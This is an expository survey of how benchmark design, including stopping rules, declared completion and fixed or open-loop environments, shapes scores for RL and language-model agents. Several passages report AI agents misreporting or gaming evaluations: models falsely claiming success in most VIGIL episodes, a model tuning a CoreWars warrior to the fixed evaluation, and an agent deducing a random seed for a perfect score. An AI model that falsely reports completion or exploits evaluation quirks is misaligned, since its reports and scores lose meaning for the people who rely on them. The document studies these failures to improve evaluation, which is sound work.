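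Stopping rules matter even more when a task is supposed to test memory. The robot tasks in LIBERO-Mem are meant to require an agent to keep track of its progress. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) found that π0.5, a policy with no memory, succeeded almost every time on several of them under the standard limit of 600 steps. The paper's explanation is that a policy can cycle through actions and pass when the success condition comes true, whether or not it has kept count.

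The researchers responded by setting a separate step limit for each task, based on the lengths of the training demonstrations. Their own memory-equipped policy then averaged 80.8% over ten tasks, against 65.2% for π0.5. On one task the scores were 85.6% and 40.0%. The tighter limits separate the policies, but they are an indirect remedy because they also penalise an agent that tracks its progress accurately but works slowly. Requiring the agent to declare the task finished would test more directly whether it can track its progress.

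### What an ending tells the agent

When the environment ends an attempt, it also supplies information that the agent would otherwise have to work out. Cart-pole is an extreme case, because everything the agent learns about falling comes from the episode ending. Every step earns a point, including the one on which the pole falls, so the points don't distinguish balancing from falling. If the simulator kept running after the fall, an agent with its pole hanging straight down would collect the full 500 points.

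Many Atari games give the player several lives, and researchers have disagreed about whether losing one should end an episode. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes two practices that were common at the time. In the earliest published results, episodes ended only when the game was over. DQN's developers ended training episodes whenever the agent lost a life, although their test episodes still covered the whole game.

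A constructed example shows why the second practice helps an agent learn. Suppose the agent earns one point per step and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99, so a long stretch of play is worth about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. After losing a life, it goes ten steps without points before play resumes. The value of its position just after the loss is about 0.99¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 90. The estimate drops by only a tenth, even though the agent has lost one of perhaps three lives, because the end of the game is too far away to count for much. If losing a life ends the episode, the algorithm assigns no future reward to that moment, so the estimate drops from 100 to 0 and the agent no longer has to discover that lives are limited.

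Machado and colleagues cite earlier work in which ending episodes at the loss of a life made agents perform worse. One plausible reason is that the agent ignores any reward it could earn with its remaining lives, so it has no reason to sacrifice a life to open a route it could use in the next one. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because they question whether ending them earlier is useful and partly because they think a general agent should get as little game-specific information as possible.

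Ending an attempt as soon as it succeeds can also give the model information. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) had six general-purpose AI models control a simulated robot arm on ten household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 44%. The models could call a "done" function, but no call could succeed, because the success check runs after every control step and ends the episode once the task is complete. A model therefore gets another turn only if it has not finished.

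Espinola and colleagues kept the "done" function because a call to it shows that the model has mistaken an unfinished task for a finished one. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 was supposed to put alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. It put in the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup, left the soup on the table, and called "done". Counting these calls shows how often a model makes this mistake, but not how often it would have recognised a real success, because a successful episode ends before the model can call "done". The 44% therefore measures how often the model reached the goal, and some of those episodes may have ended partway through a movement the model had planned to continue.

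*LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra both in simulation and on real robots. In simulation, the agent's request to stop ends the trial only if an independent evaluator confirms that the task is complete. A premature request uses some of the agent's budget but doesn't end the trial, and an agent that finds the trial still running could infer that it has more to do. On the real robots, the researchers judge success from video after the trial has ended.

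### The "done" action in navigation

The same problem arose earlier in navigation tasks, where an agent has to find a place or an object in an unfamiliar building. Some early work ended the episode and recorded a success as soon as the agent came close enough. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's recommendations on evaluation, rejected this on the grounds that an agent has to understand that it has arrived, which automatic stopping cannot test.

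One proposed remedy is a special action, "DONE", with which the agent signals that it is ready for evaluation. The evaluator measures the agent's distance from the goal at that moment, even if the agent was closer earlier. An agent that never gives the signal fails, even if it is standing on the goal.

Anderson and colleagues also proposed a measure that became standard, Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL. It is the average, over all episodes, of a score $e$:

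$$e = \begin{cases} \dfrac{d}{\max(d,\,a)} & \text{if the episode succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the shortest walking distance to the goal, and $a$ is the distance the agent walked. Suppose the goal is 10 metres away in each of four episodes. The agent stops at the goal after walking 10 metres in the first episode, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. In the fourth it walks straight to the goal, continues past it and never signals. Its SPL is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or about 0.44, and its ordinary success rate is 75%.

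Navigation researchers often also report a more generous figure, the oracle success rate. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines it as the share of episodes in which the agent comes within the success radius at any step. The agent in the example scores 100%. This measure applies the any-step rule, which scores the agent as if it knew exactly when to stop. An agent that wanders through every room would also score 100%, given enough time. The oracle rate is useful mainly for comparison with the ordinary success rate, since a large gap between them indicates that agents have trouble knowing when to stop.

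That gap is still large in some recent systems. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to find named objects by imitating an expert. On kinds of object it had not been trained to seek, it came within 0.25 metres of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. Liu and colleagues then gave the same policy a correct description, before each action, of which objects were in view and how far away the goal was. Success rose to 89%, and failures after reaching the goal fell from 24% of episodes to 5%. Those that remained were all timeouts rather than stops in the wrong place.

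They attribute the agent's difficulty with stopping to its training data. An expert searches a building in much the same way whatever the target, so the agent sees thousands of useful examples of searching, but each demonstration contains only one example of stopping, at the end. Under an any-step rule, this policy would have succeeded about three times in four, and the score would not have shown that it often walked past its target.

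Requiring an agent to declare that it has finished makes its score depend more on the success check. One benchmark that Liu and colleagues used credited a stop only if the object's label matched the goal word, so an agent sent to find a couch failed if the annotator had labelled it a sofa. After they merged such labels, removed faulty episodes and revised the distance and visibility criterion, the policy with correct descriptions gained 19 points on that benchmark, while an older system, LightNav-0, gained 13. The stronger agent had lost more points under the original check because it made more valid stops that could be wrongly rejected.

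SPL is also flawed for this kind of task because it compares the agent's path with the shortest one. That comparison is unfair to an agent that has to search for the object. Liu and colleagues leave SPL out of their main results.

In some newer tests, either the agent or the environment can end an attempt. In *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), an agent explores a building to answer a question about it. The attempt ends when the agent signals that it is done, when it has used three times the reference number of steps, or when a detector finds that it has made no progress in position for eight steps. The detector saves computing time, but it means the agent never has to notice for itself that it is stuck.

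### Scoring the world and the report separately

A declaration rule alone cannot distinguish an agent that never reaches the goal from one that reaches it without noticing, because both receive a zero. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark built to tell them apart. It consists of 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, split equally among eight kinds of task. Some tasks need a single skill, such as approaching a visible object or reporting whether a microwave is open. Others combine several, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agent has between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the task.

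The agent sees only a first-person image at each step. The simulator doesn't tell it whether an action worked or whether the goal holds, since an agent with that information could simply repeat it. To finish, it must submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed". The evaluator compares this with the hidden state of the house and calculates two scores:

$$W = \mathbb{1}[\,s_T \text{ satisfies the goal}\,]$$

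$$B = \mathbb{1}[\,s_T \text{ satisfies the goal, and the agent's last action is a report that matches } s_T\,]$$

where $s_T$ is the state in which the episode ends and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $W$, world-state completion, is the last-step rule, and $B$, benchmark success, is the declaration rule. The gap $W - B$ is the share of episodes in which the agent had achieved the goal but did not correctly report it.

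Chen and colleagues compared 20 models, and the table below gives rates for five of them. The last two columns give percentages of the episodes that ended with the goal unmet and met, respectively.

| Model | W | B | W − B | Reported, goal unmet | No report, goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 1.3 | 57.4% | 0.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 | 61.1% | 4.2% |
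| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 | 14.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4.5 | 85.7% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 | 91.7% | 6.0% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B left the house in the right state almost equally often, but their benchmark success differs by 19.7 points. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 episodes but ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept navigating.

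The two scores and the report together distinguish four outcomes. In a *missed execution*, the agent never achieves the goal. In *post-attainment drift*, it achieves the goal but continues until it runs out of steps, as InternVL3.5-38B often did. In an *unsupported commitment*, it reports something that the state of the house contradicts. The fourth is a *verified success*. Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports in 69.9% of all episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%.

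For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agent may have misjudged what it saw, or it may have reported success just to end the attempt, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. Correct reports came, on average, one or two steps after the agent first met the goal.

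Chen and colleagues warn against treating the gap as a measure of reliability. A model that reports success whether or not it met the goal will rarely fail to report a real success, so its gap will be small. Claude Sonnet 4's gap of 4.1 points is close to that of Doubao-Seed-1.8, but it submitted a report in more than nine out of ten episodes where the goal was unmet. The gap also can't exceed $W$, so it shrinks on hard tasks because there are few successes that the model could fail to report.

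Another reason for caution is that the gap may understate how often agents fail to notice that they have finished. Under the definition of $W$, an agent that reaches its target and then moves away before time runs out usually gets $W = 0$, as if it had never arrived.

The failures to report might be a side effect of clumsy movement, since an agent that keeps bumping into furniture might have no steps left for a report. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two signals after each action, one for a blocked path and one for an object out of reach. Neither signal gives information about the goal. Four models improved considerably in both $W$ and $B$. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, gained 13.9 points in $W$ and 13.0 in $B$. The other six gained at most 4.5 points in $W$ and 3.0 in $B$. InternVL3.5-38B hit 7.4 obstacles per episode instead of 11.9, but its rate of episodes without a report hardly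 changed. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it gained only 0.9 points in $B$, partly because it ran out of steps more often.

This is good evidence that clumsy movement does not explain everything, but weaker evidence that moving and reporting are fully separate abilities, because the signals removed only some of the obstacles.

The same recorded attempts also show how much a ranking can depend on the stopping rule. Chen and colleagues left the agents' movements unchanged and recalculated $B$ as if every attempt had ended with a report of "success". This eliminated a gap of almost 20 points between two agents. InternVL3.5-38B rose from 17.4% to 29.1%, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 fell from 37.1% to 28.6% because "success" is always wrong in tasks that ask whether something is open or switched on.

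The main patterns held when the researchers removed two warnings against premature claims from the instructions, and $B$ changed by at most 4.8 points across 20 openly available configurations. But all the results come from one simulator and one way of reporting, and the compulsory report may cause errors that a plain stop button would not. The models are also older than those that Espinola and colleagues tested, so their individual scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

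### When software agents finish, and when they merely stop

Agents that work with code and office software usually decide when to stop, within a budget. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 52,168 attempts on six benchmarks by several language models in different harnesses. In addition to each benchmark's own score, it recorded whether the attempt ended normally and left something the evaluator could score. It calls the share of such attempts the valid completion rate.

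A normal ending was a poor guide to success on ClawMark, a benchmark of office-style work spread over several days. The model Kimi K2.7 ended every attempt normally in the Codex CLI harness but scored 12.0 out of 100. In the OpenCode harness, it ended 88% of attempts normally and scored 70.4. In the DeepAgents harness, it ended 53% normally and scored 58.7, and nearly a third of that score came from attempts that ended abnormally.

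Zhang and colleagues looked for one way of stopping too early, in which the model's reasoning describes an action it is about to take, but its response contains neither the action nor any visible text. They found this in 40.5% of Kimi's attempts in the Pi CLI harness, where its score was also about 12, and in 6.75% of those in Codex CLI. In nearly every case, no later response followed. Affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others in the same harness, so most of the shortfall in scores must have another cause.

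Other agents run for too long. When the model Qwen3.6 tried to repair software in Pi CLI, the 5% of attempts that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of all tokens used, and failed attempts accounted for almost all of the total. The pass rate doesn't measure token use.

A pass rate also doesn't distinguish a false claim of completion from an honest failure. An agent scores zero whether it submits a broken repair as finished, admits it could not find the fault, or runs out of time. The false claim is usually the worst for someone relying on the agent, because nothing prompts them to check the work. VIGIL labels false reports separately, but an agent that correctly reports failure still gets $B = 0$. A benchmark advertised as measuring reliability would need to report the rate of false claims alongside the success rate.

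Counting only the successes that end normally can change a comparison between harnesses. On a set of 45 software repairs, the model MiniMax M3 scored 31.1% in DeepAgents and 30.6% in Codex CLI under the official rule. When Zhang and colleagues credited only successful attempts that also ended normally, the DeepAgents score fell to 25.6% and the Codex CLI score stayed the same. Scores fell in 35 of the 72 combinations of model, harness and benchmark they compared, but the overall order of the four harnesses did not change. The official rule better suits someone who wants to know whether the code was repaired, since a good repair is still useful if the harness crashes afterwards. Someone who plans to leave the agent unattended also needs to know whether it can finish and hand over the work.

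## Dynamics that the task never makes the agent face

An agent can last as long as a task requires, and stop at the right moment, without reacting to anything it observes. Cart-pole's equations contain no random term, so if every episode began in the same state, an agent could record the pushes from one successful attempt and replay them without using its sensors. Engineers call this kind of policy open-loop because it chooses actions based only on elapsed time, whereas a closed-loop policy reacts to observations.

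Cart-pole's random start prevents an agent from succeeding by replaying recorded pushes, even though the starting states differ very little. When two nearly upright poles receive the same pushes, the difference between their angles grows by about 8% per step. If the pole starts a thousandth of a radian away from where it started in the recording, the two angles differ by 12° after about 80 steps, or 1.6 seconds, and the pole falls. The simulator varies the starting angle by up to fifty times that much in each direction.

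Many tasks start identically every time or have dynamics in which small differences die out. An agent can pass such tasks by replaying a fixed sequence of actions without observing anything, so a pass doesn't show whether it can observe and react.

### Why observations are unnecessary in a fixed world

Suppose a task always starts in the state $s_0$, and each later state depends only on the current state and action, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. Each step earns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, there are finitely many actions, and an episode lasts $T$ steps. A sequence of actions then determines everything that happens, including the total reward:

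$$G(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

There are finitely many action sequences, so at least one, $a^*$, earns the highest possible total. No policy has a higher expected total than an agent that replays $a^*$, regardless of what the policy observes or remembers.

To prove this, take any policy $\pi$. It may use observations, memory or random choices, but in each episode it ends up playing some sequence $a$, and it earns exactly $G(a)$. If $P^\pi(a)$ is the probability that it plays $a$, its expected total is

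$$\sum_a P^\pi(a)\,G(a) \;\le\; \max_a G(a) = G(a^*)$$

because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged.

Partial observability doesn't change this limit, because noisy or blocked sensors may affect which action sequences a policy plays but not the reward each sequence earns. The result also holds for a team whose members can't communicate. Each "action" in the sequence is then a list with one entry per member, and each member follows its own entry at each time step. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) state this team version in *SMACv2*, where each member needs to know only the time step and its own identity.

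The proof fails if the start or the transitions are random, because the same sequence of actions can then earn different totals, and a policy that observes events can adjust. Dec-Tiger, a small standard puzzle used in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023), shows how much this can matter. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one, and each agent can open a door or listen. Listening subtracts 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The pair earns 20 points if both open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors.

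If the tiger were always on the right, both agents would open the left door immediately. With the tiger placed at random, suppose each agent listens once and then opens the door away from the sound. The expected result of opening the doors is

$$0.85^2 \times 20 \;-\; 0.15^2 \times 50 \;-\; 0.255 \times 100 \approx -12.2$$

where 0.255 is the chance that they heard different things. Listening a second time costs the pair only 2 points, so it is better even if the episode then ends. If the agents could compare notes, and opened a door only when they agreed, the same step would be worth about +12.8. Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing what the other agent heard.

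Ellis and colleagues call partial observability *meaningful* when one agent observes something relevant to another agent's present or future choices that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own observations. The sounds in Dec-Tiger are an example. Facts that no agent can discover don't count, because no policy can use them. In a fixed world, no observation counts, because every agent can follow its part of $a^*$ without the information. The definition concerns teams, so it doesn't cover a single agent that has to remember something it saw earlier.

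### Memorised Atari games

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment started each game in the same state. Machado and colleagues demonstrate the consequences with the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit this determinism. The Brute stores every history it has tried as a branch of a tree, without interpreting the screen. Because the same actions always produce the same result, it learns a branch's exact reward in one visit. It follows the best branch found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one.

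They compared it with the learning algorithm DQN after 50 million frames of play. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes, first in the fixed games and then with a modification called sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
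| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the fixed games, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, but far lower on the other three. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The Brute's failure on Freeway is evidence about how hard it is to find a good action sequence. It doesn't show that Freeway requires an agent to look at the screen, because by the argument above, anyone could record DQN's actions in one fixed game and replay them blind for the same score.

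Sticky actions make playback unreliable. At each time step, the environment ignores the agent's new choice with probability $\varsigma$ and repeats the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

Machado and colleagues set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. The chance that ten changes of action all take effect on time is then $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, so a recording soon stops matching the game. An agent that watches the screen can see what happened and correct for it. The Brute lost 62% of its score on Beam Rider and at least 87% on the other games. DQN lost 11% on Asterix and at most 3% elsewhere. A third method, the algorithm Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed visual features, lost at most 19%.

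Other ways of adding randomness have drawbacks. Some researchers made the agent wait for a random number of frames before play began, but play after the wait was still predictable, and methods like the Brute still did well. In Freeway the wait had no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones disrupts playback, but it also penalises careful play. In Q\*bert, for example, a single wrong jump can send the player off a pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can change its action before it lands and will usually avoid the fall.

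These results reveal a weakness in the benchmark more than in DQN. Scores from the fixed games could not show whether an agent had memorised its moves or was reacting to the game, but DQN's small losses suggest that it had learned to react. Not every agent had. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone in which an agent trained on fixed games beat one trained with slight disturbances when the test was also fixed, but did worse than it under several kinds of mild randomness.

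### Open-loop armies in StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, was supposed to be much harder to memorise. It consists of 14 small battles from the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent, which sees only part of the battle, controls each friendly soldier or vehicle, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. Researchers widely used SMAC to test whether agents could learn to coordinate despite their limited views. By 2022, the best algorithms won most of the battles almost every time.

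Ellis and colleagues trained two versions of two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to test whether the agents needed to see the battle. The closed-loop version received the usual observations and the time step. The open-loop version received only the time step and the agent's identity. Both versions could use the full state of the battle during training, as is normal for these algorithms, but not when playing.

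The open-loop agents did worse overall, but their results varied greatly between maps. On four maps, including 2s3z, open-loop MAPPO performed indistinguishably from closed-loop MAPPO. On 8m_vs_9m, where eight marines face nine, the open-loop version did much worse but still won often. At least one of the two algorithms found a good open-loop policy on all but four maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

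The successes show that an agent can play the other ten maps well without looking at the battle. The failures are weaker evidence that these four maps test reaction, because a learning algorithm can miss a sequence of actions that works. On the map 2c_vs_64zg, for example, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, while open-loop QMIX did well. Corridor requires six soldiers to block a narrow passage against 24 attackers, a tactic that may simply be hard to discover.

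In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the battle and trained a model to predict QMIX's estimate of future reward from the time step alone. For most of an episode, the typical error was 5–10% of the average estimate, and it peaked at about 15%. Knowing how long the battle had lasted was therefore nearly enough to tell how well it was going.

This supports the conclusion that battles unfold in much the same way each time, but it is weaker evidence than the open-loop wins, because predicting the value of a position is easier than choosing the right action in it. If the best and second-best actions differ in value by only a few per cent, an agent could still need its observations to choose between them.

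SMAC also hides little important information from the agents. Units can see farther than they can shoot, and the two sides start close together, so each agent can usually see what it needs to choose a target.

Ellis and colleagues responded with SMACv2, which randomises each team's unit types and starting positions in every episode. It also gives each unit type its own sight and attack ranges, and sets a minimum attack range. Open-loop agents could not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map, including maps where MAPPO and QMIX won often. In the prediction experiment, hiding the battle increased the error by at most 7% of the average estimate on the SMAC maps tested, but by at least 12% on the SMACv2 maps.

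SMACv2 therefore requires agents to observe something. They may not have to keep observing, though, because the added randomness comes before the battle starts. If the fighting that follows is as predictable as in SMAC, an agent could in principle plan from the opening positions and carry out the plan without observing anything further. Machado and colleagues made the same objection to random starts in Atari. Testing an agent that sees only the first moment of each battle would check for this more directly than testing one that sees nothing.

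Random starts don't make the hidden information meaningful either, so Ellis and colleagues built a separate extension in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it. Each of the others can see it later with probability $p$, and the recommended setting is $p = 0$. Trained agents came close to solving some maps at $p = 1$ but did poorly at $p = 0$. This gap was clear only after the researchers removed the list of available attacks that each agent normally receives, because the list showed which enemies were in range even when the agent couldn't see them.

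Another SMAC variant, Phan and colleagues' MessySMAC, makes observations unreliable and varies the starting states more, so agents face uncertainty throughout the battle.

### Teams whose members are too predictable

In a multi-agent task, the other agents are part of the dynamics, and training all the agents together can remove the uncertainty that the others are supposed to create. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) shows this for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) with a four-agent game. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts what the others will choose, and the team earns more when the predictions are right. Each agent normally sees the previous actions of two neighbours, but some agents are given no observations, not even the time step.

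| Agents | Score with partners trained alongside | Score with two unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory network, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because they had settled on predictable habits. When the researchers replaced two team members with agents that followed fixed rules, all four versions lost about half their score.

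Changing the partners was enough to make the task require observation and memory, and agents that had both learned to use them. Tessera and colleagues trained new teams with two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, so no prior agreement could help. Agents with memory learned to identify the cycle, those without memory did worse, and blind agents failed.

The same team went on to audit 37 scenarios from popular cooperative benchmarks. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared agents that had memory with agents that could react only to their current observation, and also measured whether the agents with memory used it. That measure is

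$$\frac{I(H_t;\,A_t \mid O_t)}{\mathbb{H}(A_t \mid O_t)}$$

where $O_t$ is the current observation, $H_t$ the agent's memory and $A_t$ its action. The numerator is the extra information that memory gives about the action to someone who already knows the observation. Dividing by $\mathbb{H}(A_t \mid O_t)$, the uncertainty left once the observation is known, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

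Every learned policy depended on its history to some extent, but only 43% of the scenarios needed memory for a high score. An agent's use of memory is therefore poor evidence that the task requires it. Coordination was common, but agents often matched their simultaneous actions by convention, without adapting to what a partner had done before.

The Multi-Particle Environments, a simple set of tasks, were the only suite in which every scenario met all four of the audit's criteria for memory and coordination. In one scenario, a speaker that can't move sees the goal and has to guide a listener to it using a narrow message channel. The design is crude compared with StarCraft, but the listener has no other way to find out where to go. Memory helped more in this task than in the other two examined closely.

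The audit included maps based on both SMAC and SMACv2, but its 43% figure covers all the suites together, so it doesn't show whether SMACv2 itself requires memory. The figure also depends on how well current methods train networks with memory. If those networks learn slowly, memory will appear less useful than it could be. Memory may also help in cases where a comparison finds no significant benefit.

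### Walking by the clock

Locomotion looks like a task that should require feedback, since a robot that can't sense itself tipping over can't correct its balance. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this on five standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where simulated bodies earn rewards mainly for moving forward. They gave each joint a target position that follows a simple wave:

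$$q_i(t) = a_i\,\sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

The amplitude $a_i$, offset $b_i$ and phase shift $\varphi_i$ can differ between joints. The angle $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the wave is positive and at another otherwise, and all joints share these two speeds. A search procedure tuned about a dozen numbers per task by trying different values and comparing total rewards. Nothing in the formula depends on what the robot senses, so a programmer could calculate every target before the episode begins.

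The table compares these oscillators with the learning algorithms SAC and PPO after a million training steps. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
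| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The oscillators beat PPO on three tasks and SAC on one. PPO's published results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the standard error. This may be a copying mistake, so those two comparisons are less reliable.

The oscillator approach still uses some sensor feedback. A simple controller reads each joint's position and speed and calculates the torque needed to reach the target. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one. The policy itself receives no information about whether the body is upright or moving.

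The oscillators have no observations and can produce only simple repeating waves. Either limitation could explain SAC's large lead on four tasks, so the comparison can't show that feedback is useful there. A more complicated recorded motion might close much of the gap. The results do show that a moderate score on these tasks, even one as high as PPO's on Ant, isn't evidence that an agent can balance or recover.

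Tests with disturbances separated the two abilities better. When Raffin and colleagues applied 5-newton pushes in random directions, about 50 per episode, the oscillators' performance fell, as expected of a policy that can't detect pushes. Noise or failure in a sensor didn't affect the oscillators, but SAC's performance deteriorated quickly. When the researchers added noise to that sensor during training, SAC learned to ignore it, so the original agent had depended on a reading the task didn't require.

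The researchers then trained both methods in a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints, and ran the resulting controllers on the real robot without further adjustment. SAC walked at 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 in reality, 5% of its simulated speed, because its rapid, jerky commands didn't suit the motors. The oscillators, which unlike SAC could not react to the robot's state, kept 65% of their speed, going from 0.55 to 0.36. This was the fastest walking gait recorded for that robot.

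This complicates the rule that a benchmark is bad if an open-loop policy does well on it. The open-loop policy had found a smooth gait that suited the robot's body, and the policy that scored higher in simulation walked worse on the real robot. But each real trial was short and tested forward speed, not recovery from a fall. Raffin and colleagues accept that open-loop control can't recover from a fall and suggest combining it with feedback.

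Whether an open-loop success discredits a benchmark depends on the advertised skill. Finding a good sequence of actions can be very hard even when nothing is uncertain. Solving a fixed maze, for example, takes planning. A fixed SMAC map can test whether an algorithm learns to concentrate its soldiers' fire on one enemy at a time. But an open-loop win on that map is poor evidence of coordination under uncertainty, which is what researchers wanted SMAC to measure.

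### Language-model agents in worlds that wait

Game-playing agents usually train for millions of steps on the same task they are later tested on, so they can memorise it. A language-model agent often sees a task for the first time when the test begins, so it has to read the files or web pages to learn what they contain, even if they never change. The proof shows that a successful blind sequence exists, but not that an agent new to the task could know it. Almost any coding task has such a sequence, since someone who already has the answer could type it without looking at the files.

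For these agents, showing that a task has an open-loop solution is therefore too weak a criticism. Huang and colleagues' measure of depth avoids this problem by requiring a strategy that works in every starting state consistent with the instructions.

A fixed world removes the need to notice change. Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest flight on a frozen copy of a travel website. It finds a fare on its second step and pays on its thirtieth. The fare can't have changed, so an agent that never rechecks it scores as well as one that does. On the live site, the agent that never rechecks might buy the wrong ticket or fail to notice that the flight had sold out. Its score on the frozen copy is good evidence that it can find and compare fares, but doesn't show how it handles outdated information.

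If the world changes only when the agent acts, the task also doesn't penalize slow thinking. This is true even of cart-pole, where the simulator waits for each push. By its equations, a pole that starts at rest with a 1° lean would reach the 12° limit in about 0.8 seconds without a push. A language model could take ten minutes to choose that push and still pass the simulated task, but it could not balance a real pole that way.

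People are another source of change that benchmarks often simplify. A customer who follows a fixed script supplies the same facts however clumsily the agent asks for them. In the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench (2025), by contrast, a simulated customer can act on the same system as the agent. In one part, the customer operates a faulty phone and the agent has to explain what to do. Agents do markedly worse when control is shared than in the benchmark's solo setting, where the agent controls everything itself.

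The technical problem is the same in both settings, so when an agent can fix the phone alone but fails with the customer, the cause is probably the conversation or the handover. However, the simulated customer may be at fault in some of these failures, and a language model playing a customer may be more patient and consistent than a real one.

Fixed opponents raise a similar problem. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task based on CoreWars, a game in which small programs called warriors try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. The agent had to write one robust warrior. It played each opponent for 100 consecutive rounds, without randomness, and could keep a small memory between rounds.

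Claude Opus 4.8 noticed this structure. The warrior it wrote alternated between two prepared strategies in the early rounds, recorded which one won more often, and used that one for the rest. The model also tuned the warrior against the exact evaluation it would face. Shao and colleagues conclude that the score rewarded using the fixed format instead of skill in designing warriors, and that the warrior wouldn't generalise to a different opponent or to an evaluation without memory.

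That conclusion seems only partly right. Trying two strategies and keeping the better one is a form of adaptation, and it could work against a new opponent if either strategy suited it. It would fail if the opponent changed every round or if the evaluation erased the memory. Shao and colleagues propose both changes but did not measure how far the score would fall. They also selected the Terminal-Bench attempts for review because the attempts looked suspicious, so the case does not show how common such solutions are.

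Adding randomness helps only if the agent can't predict it. Shao and colleagues built another test in which an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The program generated its "random" numbers from a starting value, or seed, that the agent could work out. After working out the seed, the agent knew the best option in every round, and its score rose from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0. The task no longer tested that agent's decisions under uncertainty, although it still appeared to.

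### Keeping a changing test reproducible

Zhu and colleagues recommend frozen websites because a live site can be redesigned or go offline between two evaluations. An agent tested in March could then face a different task from one tested in June. Freezing the site keeps the comparison fair, but the benchmark then never tests whether agents can cope with change.

A test can vary and still be controlled, so the conflict is less severe than it looks. With sticky actions, for example, each game unfolds differently, but every agent faces the same probability of a repeated action, and other researchers can reproduce the average result. Machado and colleagues contrast this with letting the environment run in real time, which also discourages memorisation but makes results depend on the computer's speed.

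A web benchmark could do the same with a frozen site and a schedule of changes. In the flight task, the fare might rise at a random point between the agent's first search and its payment. The designers would publish the rule that generates the changes but keep the seeds for the actual test private. Anyone could then check that the changes were reasonable, and no agent could learn them in advance. The benchmark would still miss changes that its designers had not thought of, which do occur on live sites.

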